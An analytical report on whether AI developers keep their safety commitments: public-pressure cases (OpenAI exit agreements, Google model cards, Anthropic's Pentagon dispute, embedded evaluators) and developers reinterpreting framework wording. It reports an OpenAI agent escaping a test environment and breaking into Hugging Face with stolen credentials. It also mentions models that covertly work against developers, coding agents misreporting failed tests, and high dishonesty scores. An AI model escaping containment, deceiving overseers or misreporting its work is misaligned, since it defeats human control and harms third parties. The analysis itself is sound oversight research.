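The wording was also unclear. One of the sources said that OpenAI had never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, adding up to 20%. The reports describe a clear breach if it meant 20% each year, but if it meant 5%, OpenAI could have kept its promise in the first year without giving the team close to 20%. OpenAI could even have argued that it would deliver most of the compute in the final year, in which case nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

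The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone could tell whether the company would keep its promise. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams. OpenAI could therefore say that research on the problem continued, but the team it had promised the compute to no longer existed.

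The episode did not affect OpenAI's first place in Wang and colleagues' study, because the compute pledge was not one of the White House commitments and the study did not use press reports. OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research because it had written its Preparedness Framework.

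## Has public pressure changed what an AI developer did?

Counting kept promises does not show whether public pressure worked, because a developer may have meant to keep them anyway. Individual disputes are better evidence. If a company abandons an established practice within days of a news report, the report probably mattered. Publicity may have added little, however, if a regulator was also investigating the company or its engineers had just discovered a serious danger.

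This section examines five disputes between 2024 and 2026. In one, a government pressured a company to drop its promise.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, shortly after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

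OpenAI had made no public promise about how it treated departing staff, so nobody could accuse it of breaking one. But the agreements silenced the people most likely to know of a breach, which lowered p in the deterrence condition for all the promises it had made.

Former employees backed up the report. Fortune (2024) said that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him. Jacob Hilton wrote on 24 May that he had signed it a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

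By then OpenAI had given way. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, which also said that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". On 23 May, six days after Piper's article, IT Brew (2024) reported that OpenAI would end the practice. OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees to release them from the ban on criticising the company. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

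This timing is hard to explain without the publicity. If Altman really hadn't known about the clause, Piper's article may have informed him more than it pressured him. Vox's second report made his account harder to accept because it showed his signature on documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI's lawyers may also have doubted that a court would uphold the ban, but they could have had the same doubts a year earlier, when Hilton signed.

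OpenAI also lost little by reversing the policy, since by its own account it had never used its power to cancel equity. Keeping the clause could have hurt recruitment, because AI companies pay researchers partly in shares and a candidate who feared losing them could go to a rival. OpenAI's quick retreat is good evidence that publicity works when a practice offends staff and is worth little to the company, but it is weaker evidence about promises that are expensive to keep.

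### Google's missing model card

On 25 March 2025, Google released what it promoted as its most capable model so far, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul. Google had labelled the release "experimental", so it could treat the full launch as still to come.

Google published the card almost a month after it released the model. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, the first version did not mention any outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them.

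Criticism may have led Google to publish the model card sooner, but Google would probably have published one anyway, since it normally does so for its models. The addition about outside testers is slightly better evidence of influence because it partly filled a gap that critics cared about, though it could also have been a routine update to an unfinished document.

The best-known protest came much later, on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians from several parties published an open letter that PauseAI's UK branch had organised. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (PauseAI, 2025). They quoted Google's Seoul promise to disclose "how, if at all" governments take part in testing, and complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether any had. According to TIME, they also asked Google to set a timetable for publishing safety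 reports on future models.

Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had checked Gemini 2.5. Reporters had failed to get this answer in the spring, so the letter, or the press interest in it, seems to have prompted the company to disclose it. The answer was less reassuring than it sounded, because TIME confirmed that Google had not given the institute access before the March release.

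The letter could not have affected the model card, which was already four months old. The parliamentarians who signed it included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and had some standing with Google DeepMind, the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain. But they threatened no penalty. Google defended its past conduct in reply and did not set the timetable they wanted.

### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

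OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm that the nonprofit controlled. At the end of 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended this control, which its leaders had previously presented as a safeguard. In a letter to regulators, former employees noted that in 2023 OpenAI's leadership had said its governance would "ensure it remains focused on" its long-term mission.

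The letter went to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials oversee charities and could challenge the plan in court. Fortune reported that the former employees asked them to halt the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control, and warned that the plan would remove the officials' power to protect the public's interest in the charity.

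OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025, after pursuing the plan for months. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with both attorneys general. OpenAI thanked both attorneys general's offices in its public statement. The commercial arm would still become a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides those of its shareholders.

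OpenAI completed the restructuring almost six months later, in October, with Microsoft holding a stake worth $135 billion and the nonprofit one worth $130 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Both attorneys general had spent months investigating. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general extracted 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The group considered the most important to be a requirement that the new company's directors put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. It called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

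The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of the legal threat, because the campaigners mainly asked officials to use their powers. OpenAI credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general, but it had a reason to include civic leaders, since a company looks better listening to the community than backing down from a possible lawsuit. Protesters alone could not have kept OpenAI from restructuring, and the memoranda recording the 20 concessions suggest that the attorneys general had most of the leverage.

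The campaigners probably still influenced the attorneys general, perhaps by making legal action more likely or by affecting what the officials asked for. Both attorneys general hold elected office, so they had reason to notice objections from former employees and civic groups. The former employees could also explain why nonprofit control mattered for safety, which a state charity regulator might not have seen for itself.

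### Anthropic's limits on military use

Early in 2026, Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the military using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

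In February, the government began threatening to penalise Anthropic unless it gave up a published principle, according to the digital rights organisation EFF (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 3 March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that stops the government and its contractors from using a company's products on government projects. The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global.

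Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it had probably violated the company's rights to free speech and due process (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them (Fortune, 2026).

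This did not restore the company's position. Anthropic was fighting a separate designation, under a different statute, in a federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused to pause it, and *Anthropic loses an appeal attempting to pause its supply chain risk designation* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would remain shut out of new contracts. Even after Lin ruled against the Pentagon, a senior official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

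In the deterrence condition, G had become very large, since breaking the promise would have let Anthropic keep the contract and avoid the blacklist. Anthropic kept the promise anyway. Fear of public criticism may have played a part, because its staff might have reacted badly to a retreat, as might customers who had chosen it for its reputation on safety. But Amodei had defended the limits as a matter of principle, and his own convictions would explain the refusal just as well. In either case, Anthropic's conduct did not change, so public pressure cannot have changed it.

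The court rulings did not enforce the promise either. They protected Anthropic from retaliation, but a judge could not have stopped the company from dropping the two limits the next day. EFF likewise saw no permanent safeguard in the August ruling, because Congress has left Americans' privacy dependent on what private companies are willing to refuse.

OpenAI also changed its own Pentagon contract during the dispute. The change may have been a response to public criticism, but by itself it is weak evidence that critics forced it, because the Pentagon had to agree and OpenAI was competing for staff and customers with a company that had just taken a public stand.

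### The pauses after the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Other developers then admitted similar incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

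OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 28 September it would hold back a more advanced model because its own researchers had raised concerns.

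The most natural explanation for these decisions is that the companies themselves were alarmed. A developer that has just lost control of an agent has good reason to stop similar training until it understands what went wrong, even if nobody outside the company knows about it. Another breach could hurt the company or its customers. OpenAI may also have paused because of its existing rules, since Astra had come close to the framework's Critical threshold.

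Legal risk gave OpenAI another reason for the summer's pauses. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI developers, and in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and alleged that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta also argued that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and asked the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified. The suit came too late to cause the pauses, but OpenAI could have foreseen legal trouble as soon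 as it learned of the attack.

Publicity may have influenced how the companies talked about slowing down. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 150 million views by 11 September, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Days after the resignation, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing frontier AI development, perhaps jointly with other companies. In 2023 he had rejected a call for a pause.

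This timing makes Coxon's influence look greater than it was. Altman had already said in July that he had spoken to the White House about the industry's need to adjust its pace, and OpenAI had paused training before the resignation. Both companies had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. New investors might want evidence that the companies could control their models, but they would also want new products.

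### The promise of embedded evaluators

Outside pressure better explains what Anthropic and OpenAI did next. Coxon was not the only researcher to leave and speak out, and AI company staff backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, giving the evaluators what he called "employee-like access".

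Earlier outside evaluators had mostly tested models that a company chose to show them. Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described embedded evaluators who would work inside the company, where they could watch training, follow decisions, speak directly to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

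Negotiating the agreements proved harder than making the promises. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also created two levels of more limited access for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level, where evaluators need approval to publish. It began reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

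OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research would look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. The terms were narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR:

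| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff with company hardware and office space | Four organisations; Apollo has a team of six for four months |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment |
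| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Talking to staff was a particular problem at OpenAI. If an employee OpenAI had not pre-approved contacted Apollo's team, Apollo had to involve the company before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

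Apollo also could not publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though Apollo could report any refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to go this far, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He also observed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September.

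OpenAI answered that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation. It also said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. OpenAI could restrict access in a first phase and still be making an honest attempt to reach full access later, and Altman had set no deadline.

Critics doubted this because of how OpenAI treated some of its staff. In October it fired three employees for breaking rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he later described Altman's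 promise as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

Public pressure was not the only reason the companies turned to evaluators. Anthropic was already moving in this direction in May, two months before the breach, when METR (2026) published a review of one of the company's risk reports. Both companies may also have hoped that evaluators would make regulation or a slower pace seem unnecessary. Both also signed the White House Accord, which called for an independent external auditor, so by November OpenAI was also keeping a promise to the president.

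But the Accord came 17 days after the pledges, so it is a poor explanation for them. No law required either company to promise employee-like access, and Altman had an obvious reason to match Amodei's offer. If only Anthropic had made it, people could have asked what OpenAI was hiding, just after its agents had attacked another company. Rivalry usually pushes developers to cut corners, but here a rival's promise put pressure on OpenAI to be more open.

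Afterwards, OpenAI offered evaluators less than Anthropic did, even though it was under at least as much pressure, with the breach, the dismissals and a lawsuit all in the news. Public pressure can't explain that difference, which probably came from what each company's leaders wanted or how much each company feared losing control of its secrets. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar gap between pledges and contributions in an experiment with students.

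### Which changes did pressure cause?

The table ranks the cases by how strongly they suggest that public pressure caused the change, with the events after the Hugging Face breach split in two because the evidence for them differs:

| Rank | Change | Likely effect of public pressure | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI ends its restrictive exit agreements (2024) | Caused most of the reversal | Altman may not have known about the clause |
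| 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators (2026) | Affected the timing of the promises, and probably their strength | The companies' own alarm, and a wish to avoid regulation |
| 3 | OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in control (2025) | Helped, mainly by encouraging officials to act | The attorneys general could go to court |
| 4 | Google publishes a model card and names a government tester (2025) | Obtained a small disclosure | Google would have published the card anyway |
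| 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (2026) | Unclear, probably small | The breach itself gave them reason to stop |
| 6 | Anthropic keeps its limits on military use (2026) | None visible, since its conduct did not change | The convictions of its leaders |

The exit agreements rank first because OpenAI changed an established practice within a week, without an order from any official. The case for the evaluators is weaker because several causes contributed, but Altman's same-day response to Amodei is hard to explain by private safety concerns alone. A reader who cares more about what companies deliver than what they promise might reasonably rank the nonprofit second, because its legal terms bind OpenAI's directors, while critics are still asking for the access Altman promised.

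OpenAI's exit agreements are also the case in which compliance required the least sacrifice. Officials with legal power were involved in the dispute over nonprofit control, where compliance required much more. Critics of Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a letter, and Google gave them very little. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since all six disputes became famous. Companies may have kept other promises because they feared this kind of attention, and there would be no public record of that.

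## Can a developer reinterpret or relabel its way out of a commitment?

A developer accused of breaking a promise can often reply that the promise never covered what it did. Google could give this reply when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, because it had labelled the release "experimental". If enough people believe such a reply, the developer avoids complying without seeming to break its promise. Governments have used the same tactic for decades, and political scientists have studied how it works.

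### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

Búzás (2017), in *Evading international law*, calls this tactic evasion. A state evades a rule when it deliberately follows the letter but not the purpose, so as to reduce an inconvenient obligation in a way that is arguably legal. The letter is what the detailed articles of a treaty require, and the purpose is its broad aim, which the preamble often states. Búzás illustrates the difference with the international whaling convention, whose main purpose came to be the conservation of whales:

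| | Follows the letter | Breaks the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the purpose | Australia respects the quotas and later stops whaling | A storm cuts off a state's ships by radio, so they keep whaling after the season ends |
| Defeats the purpose | Japan continues commercial whaling under permits for "scientific research" | The Soviet Union ignores quotas and kills protected species |

Japan began its research whaling programme in the Antarctic in 1987, after a ban on commercial whaling. A researcher who checked only whether states had broken the text of the ban would put Japan in the same group as Australia. The research excuse lasted until 2014, when the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits Japan was then issuing there were not for the purposes of scientific research.

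States usually turn to evasion when complying with a rule and openly violating it would both hurt them badly. France was in this position over Roma immigrants from Romania and Bulgaria. EU law gave them the right to move freely, but most French voters wanted them to leave. In 2010 journalists obtained a memo in which the interior ministry told officials to give priority to Roma when clearing camps, and the European Commission threatened to take France to court. France removed the references to Roma, and the Commission suspended its action.

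France also offered immigrants €300 per adult and €100 per child to go home "voluntarily". Most of those who accepted were Roma, many of them very poor and under threat of expulsion. A senior French official told Búzás that the government's approach was to "strictly abide by European law, but still use all the margins".

Búzás expects evasion to protect a state better in court than in public debate, because critics outside a court can appeal directly to the purpose of a rule. Critics did so in this case, and France's legal excuse did not silence them. Human Rights Watch, a UN committee and the Pope all objected, but they achieved little, and France continued.

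Even a court ruling may not end an evasion. Czech authorities had long placed large numbers of Roma children in schools for pupils with mental disabilities. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights found that the screening tests led to indirect discrimination (Helfer 2022, reviewing Búzás's *Evading International Norms*). The book follows the segregation up to 2017, ten years after the judgment.

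Evasion requires intent, which is hard to prove. Búzás suggests looking for behaviour that makes little sense unless someone was trying to get round a rule. For example, under the first Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank safety, credit guarantees cost banks more if they lasted over a year, so banks began to write 364-day guarantees and renew them repeatedly.

Some states change what they say about a norm without changing their conduct. Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, calls this rhetorical adaptation. A state draws on the norm's content to resist pressure or to make a violation look less like one. Dixon distinguishes four types (norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signalling) and traces a sequence of them in Turkey's account of the Armenian genocide over six decades. Turkish officials have argued, for example,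 that the deaths did not result from an intent to destroy Armenians as a group, which the legal definition of genocide requires. Officials who argue this accept that genocide is wrong and dispute only whether it happened.

This gives governments a way out of rhetorical entrapment, because they can keep endorsing a principle while narrowing what it covers.

### The torture memo

The United States ratified the UN Convention Against Torture in 1994. American law also made it a crime for officials to torture people abroad and defined torture as an act intended to cause "severe" physical or mental pain or suffering. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on prisoners and asked whether they would be legal.

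On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, sent its answer to the White House. Jay Bybee signed the memo, and John Yoo wrote much of it. They argued that physical pain was "severe" only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They took this language from health benefits laws, which used it to describe medical emergencies. They said mental harm had to last months or years. An interrogator also had to have severe pain as his precise objective, so one who merely knew he would cause it might not be guilty of torture.

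None of this challenged the ban on torture. In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer distinguishes disputes about which norm applies from disputes about what action a norm requires, and this was the second kind. Bybee and Yoo accepted the word "torture" but narrowed what it covered. On the same day, their office approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning.

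The definition lasted almost two years while few people knew of it. In April 2004 the American press published photographs of guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and in June The Washington Post revealed the memo. Lawyers from both parties attacked its reasoning, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month.

Publicity was not the only cause. Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, already thought its interrogation work was badly flawed, and that December he had told the Pentagon to stop relying on a similar memo. But the 2002 memo remained in force until the leak, which suggests that exposure at least affected the timing.

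Critics got the definition of torture withdrawn, but the government kept its legal permission for the interrogation methods. A replacement opinion in December 2004 called torture "abhorrent" and dropped the comparison with organ failure. In a footnote, however, the office wrote that it did not believe the new standard would have changed its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees. In 2005 it secretly approved waterboarding again.

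*A rhetorical approach to norm change* uses the American debate over "enhanced interrogation" to argue that people often enter disputes about a norm's meaning to win acceptance for their own interpretation, rather than to find a shared one. They cannot simply impose it, because a norm depends on what other people accept. But the government lawyers Bybee and Yoo did not need to persuade the public, because their office had the authority to settle the question within the government. Similarly, an internal group at an AI developer decides what the company's safety framework requires, and outsiders learn of the decision later, if at all.

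### Did a "High" rating require more safeguards?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier launch, and "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

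The dispute was over which safeguards that rating required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column reads in part, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", where misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and the column does not make it conditional on how independently the model can act.

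The column beside it describes two risks. Attackers could automate their work, and a model could get round OpenAI's own monitoring. The second risk arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which the framework defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. It based its finding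 about autonomy on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive test.

Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

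OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Safeguards against misalignment make the most sense as a response to the second risk, which the framework ties to autonomy. Under another table, OpenAI may respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any tracked category. That rule would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating alone already required these safeguards, but it would still matter for biology and AI self-improvement, where the framework does not otherwise require them.

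The critics have the better reading, however. The column that lists OpenAI's duties contains no exception. The framework instead lets the company use a safeguards report to argue that a model lacks autonomy, since "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims it may make there to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to show that it had complied. That would have put the burden of proof on the company, whereas on its own reading, weak evidence of autonomy meant that the requirement never arose.

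The confusion over OpenAI's framework predates the February 2026 dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from April 2025, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment, but that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial trigger. It called the framework unclear on this point. Because the review was written when there was no release to attack or defend, it is better evidence than anything either side wrote in February 2026. It suggests that the critics' reading was the natural one, but that a careful person could still have doubted it.

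OpenAI had also made its own reading hard to apply. In the 2025 version, it moved long-range autonomy from the tracked categories to a list of areas that needed more research, a change Mowshowitz strongly disliked (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). If OpenAI is right about the wording, one of its firmest requirements depended on long-range autonomy, which it did not yet consider ready for a threshold.

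### A new model or a mode of an old one?

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. Gallagher, the accuser, wrote the main account of the dispute, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, for the Midas Project. It reports that Google's framework promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

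The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. One week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model, and that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

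The inference is reasonable, but the timing alone does not prove it. The two scores are also not perfectly comparable, because a mode that uses more computing power on each answer can score higher than the ordinary version of the same model. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra computing power rather than from a better underlying model.

Google's label should not have mattered much under its own rule. As Gallagher quotes it, the rule fairly clearly depends on what an update can do, not on whether the company calls the result a model or a mode. "Meaningful" and "material" leave room for judgement, but a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial, even if extra computing power explains part of the increase.

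It was less clear whether Google had to publish anything. The words Gallagher quotes are about evaluation, but the Midas Project had asked about publication. If Google ran additional tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, and its first answer was an unnecessary and misleading defence. If it relied only on the old tests, it probably broke the promise. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, because Google held the evidence.

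Google's two answers are hard to reconcile, because if the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro were enough, the company had no obvious reason to run more. It may have run more as a precaution, or the spokesperson may not have known about the extra tests at first. But a company that offers a second defence after critics question the first gives them reason to doubt both.

### A limit of 50%

xAI gave its critics a number. In August 2025 it published a fuller version of its framework, which, by Gallagher's account, ruled out deploying any model that lied "more than 50% of the time" on a test called MASK. The test compares what a model answers under neutral conditions with what it answers when a prompt gives it a reason to say something false. This separates dishonesty from ignorance, since a model that is merely mistaken will give the same wrong answer both times.

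A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a reported score of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over the limit. xAI justified this by saying that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit, because MASK puts a model under pressure to make false statements, and a programmer who wants help with a database may never create that pressure. A company might sensibly decide that a specialised tool needs a different test, but it would normally write that exception into its rules before needing to use it.

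Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater for coding models, because they often act on a computer with less supervision. For example, a coding agent that reports a failed test as a success may cause damage before anyone checks. The argument is plausible, though a score on the MASK honesty benchmark does not directly measure how often a model would misreport its work.

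This text was the clearest of the four. According to Gallagher, the limit specified a test and a figure, with no exception for coding models. xAI did not dispute the result, so critics did not need to prove what had happened. The company had to argue instead that its deployment rule did not apply to this model, which it had deployed.

### The word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and therefore would not get one. Critics replied that outsiders learn what safety tests a company has run mainly from system cards, and that GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than the earlier GPT-4o.

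It is hard to say which promise OpenAI would have broken. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to report publicly on significant new models, but only those more powerful overall than any on the market. GPT-4.1 was better than the original GPT-4, so it probably qualified if that meant the market in July 2023. It probably did not qualify if that meant the market on the day of its release, because OpenAI already sold stronger reasoning models such as o1. The Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier AI, leave similar room for argument.

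OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The new version was not in force for that release, but it shows how the company was thinking. It covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and gives o1 and o3 as examples. It also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments". If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

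A critic could argue that GPT-4.1 was a major deployment, and OpenAI could answer that it was an ordinary update whose improvements it had expected. The text is ambiguous. This was the most defensible of the four excuses, because a company that has already tested a stronger model may learn little by running the full process on a weaker one.

The drawback is that the threshold for "frontier" rises each time a company releases a better model, and the company owes the public no report on models below it. Building a stronger model does not reduce the risk that a weaker one poses to the public.

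### Why these defences work

A critic has to establish what the promise required and what the company did. The four cases differ on both:

| Case | Was the text clear? | Could outsiders see the relevant facts? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Mostly; the critics' reading is better | In part; nobody has a definitive test for long-range autonomy |
| Deep Think update | Fairly clear on evaluation, unclear on publication | No; Google knew which model it was running and what it had tested |
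| Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes; there was no system card |

In three of the four, the developer could use a gap in the text or in the evidence. It only had to make the accusation look like a disagreement between experts, not show that its reading was the best one. Doing so lowers q, the chance that audiences agree a breach occurred, in the deterrence condition.

Fortune's coverage of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how quickly an accusation can become one side of an argument. On the day it published the story, the magazine changed the headline to say that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved the company's statement higher up, as Nolan notes at the end of the article. This was fair to OpenAI, but it also meant that readers saw the accusation presented as disputed, and most of them would not check it by comparing two columns of a table in a corporate policy.

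Customers and investors have little reason to do that work either. Even researchers using agreed criteria often disagreed when they scored companies on the White House commitments. An ordinary customer who hears that OpenAI and its critics interpret a sentence differently may reasonably ignore the dispute.

Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide what a voluntary commitment means. Japan had to defend its claim that its whaling was scientific before a court whose judgement it had agreed to accept. But when it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a case, the framework leaves the question to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group also assesses whether safeguards are good enough and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject them. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint did fall under a California law, SB 53, but in February 2026 the attorney general's office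 would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

Even when everyone accepts the critics' reading of a commitment, the developer may be able to meet it with weak safeguards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by separating what the framework demands from what it merely encourages or allows. For example, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. If OpenAI had accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment, it could still have declared fairly modest ones adequate.

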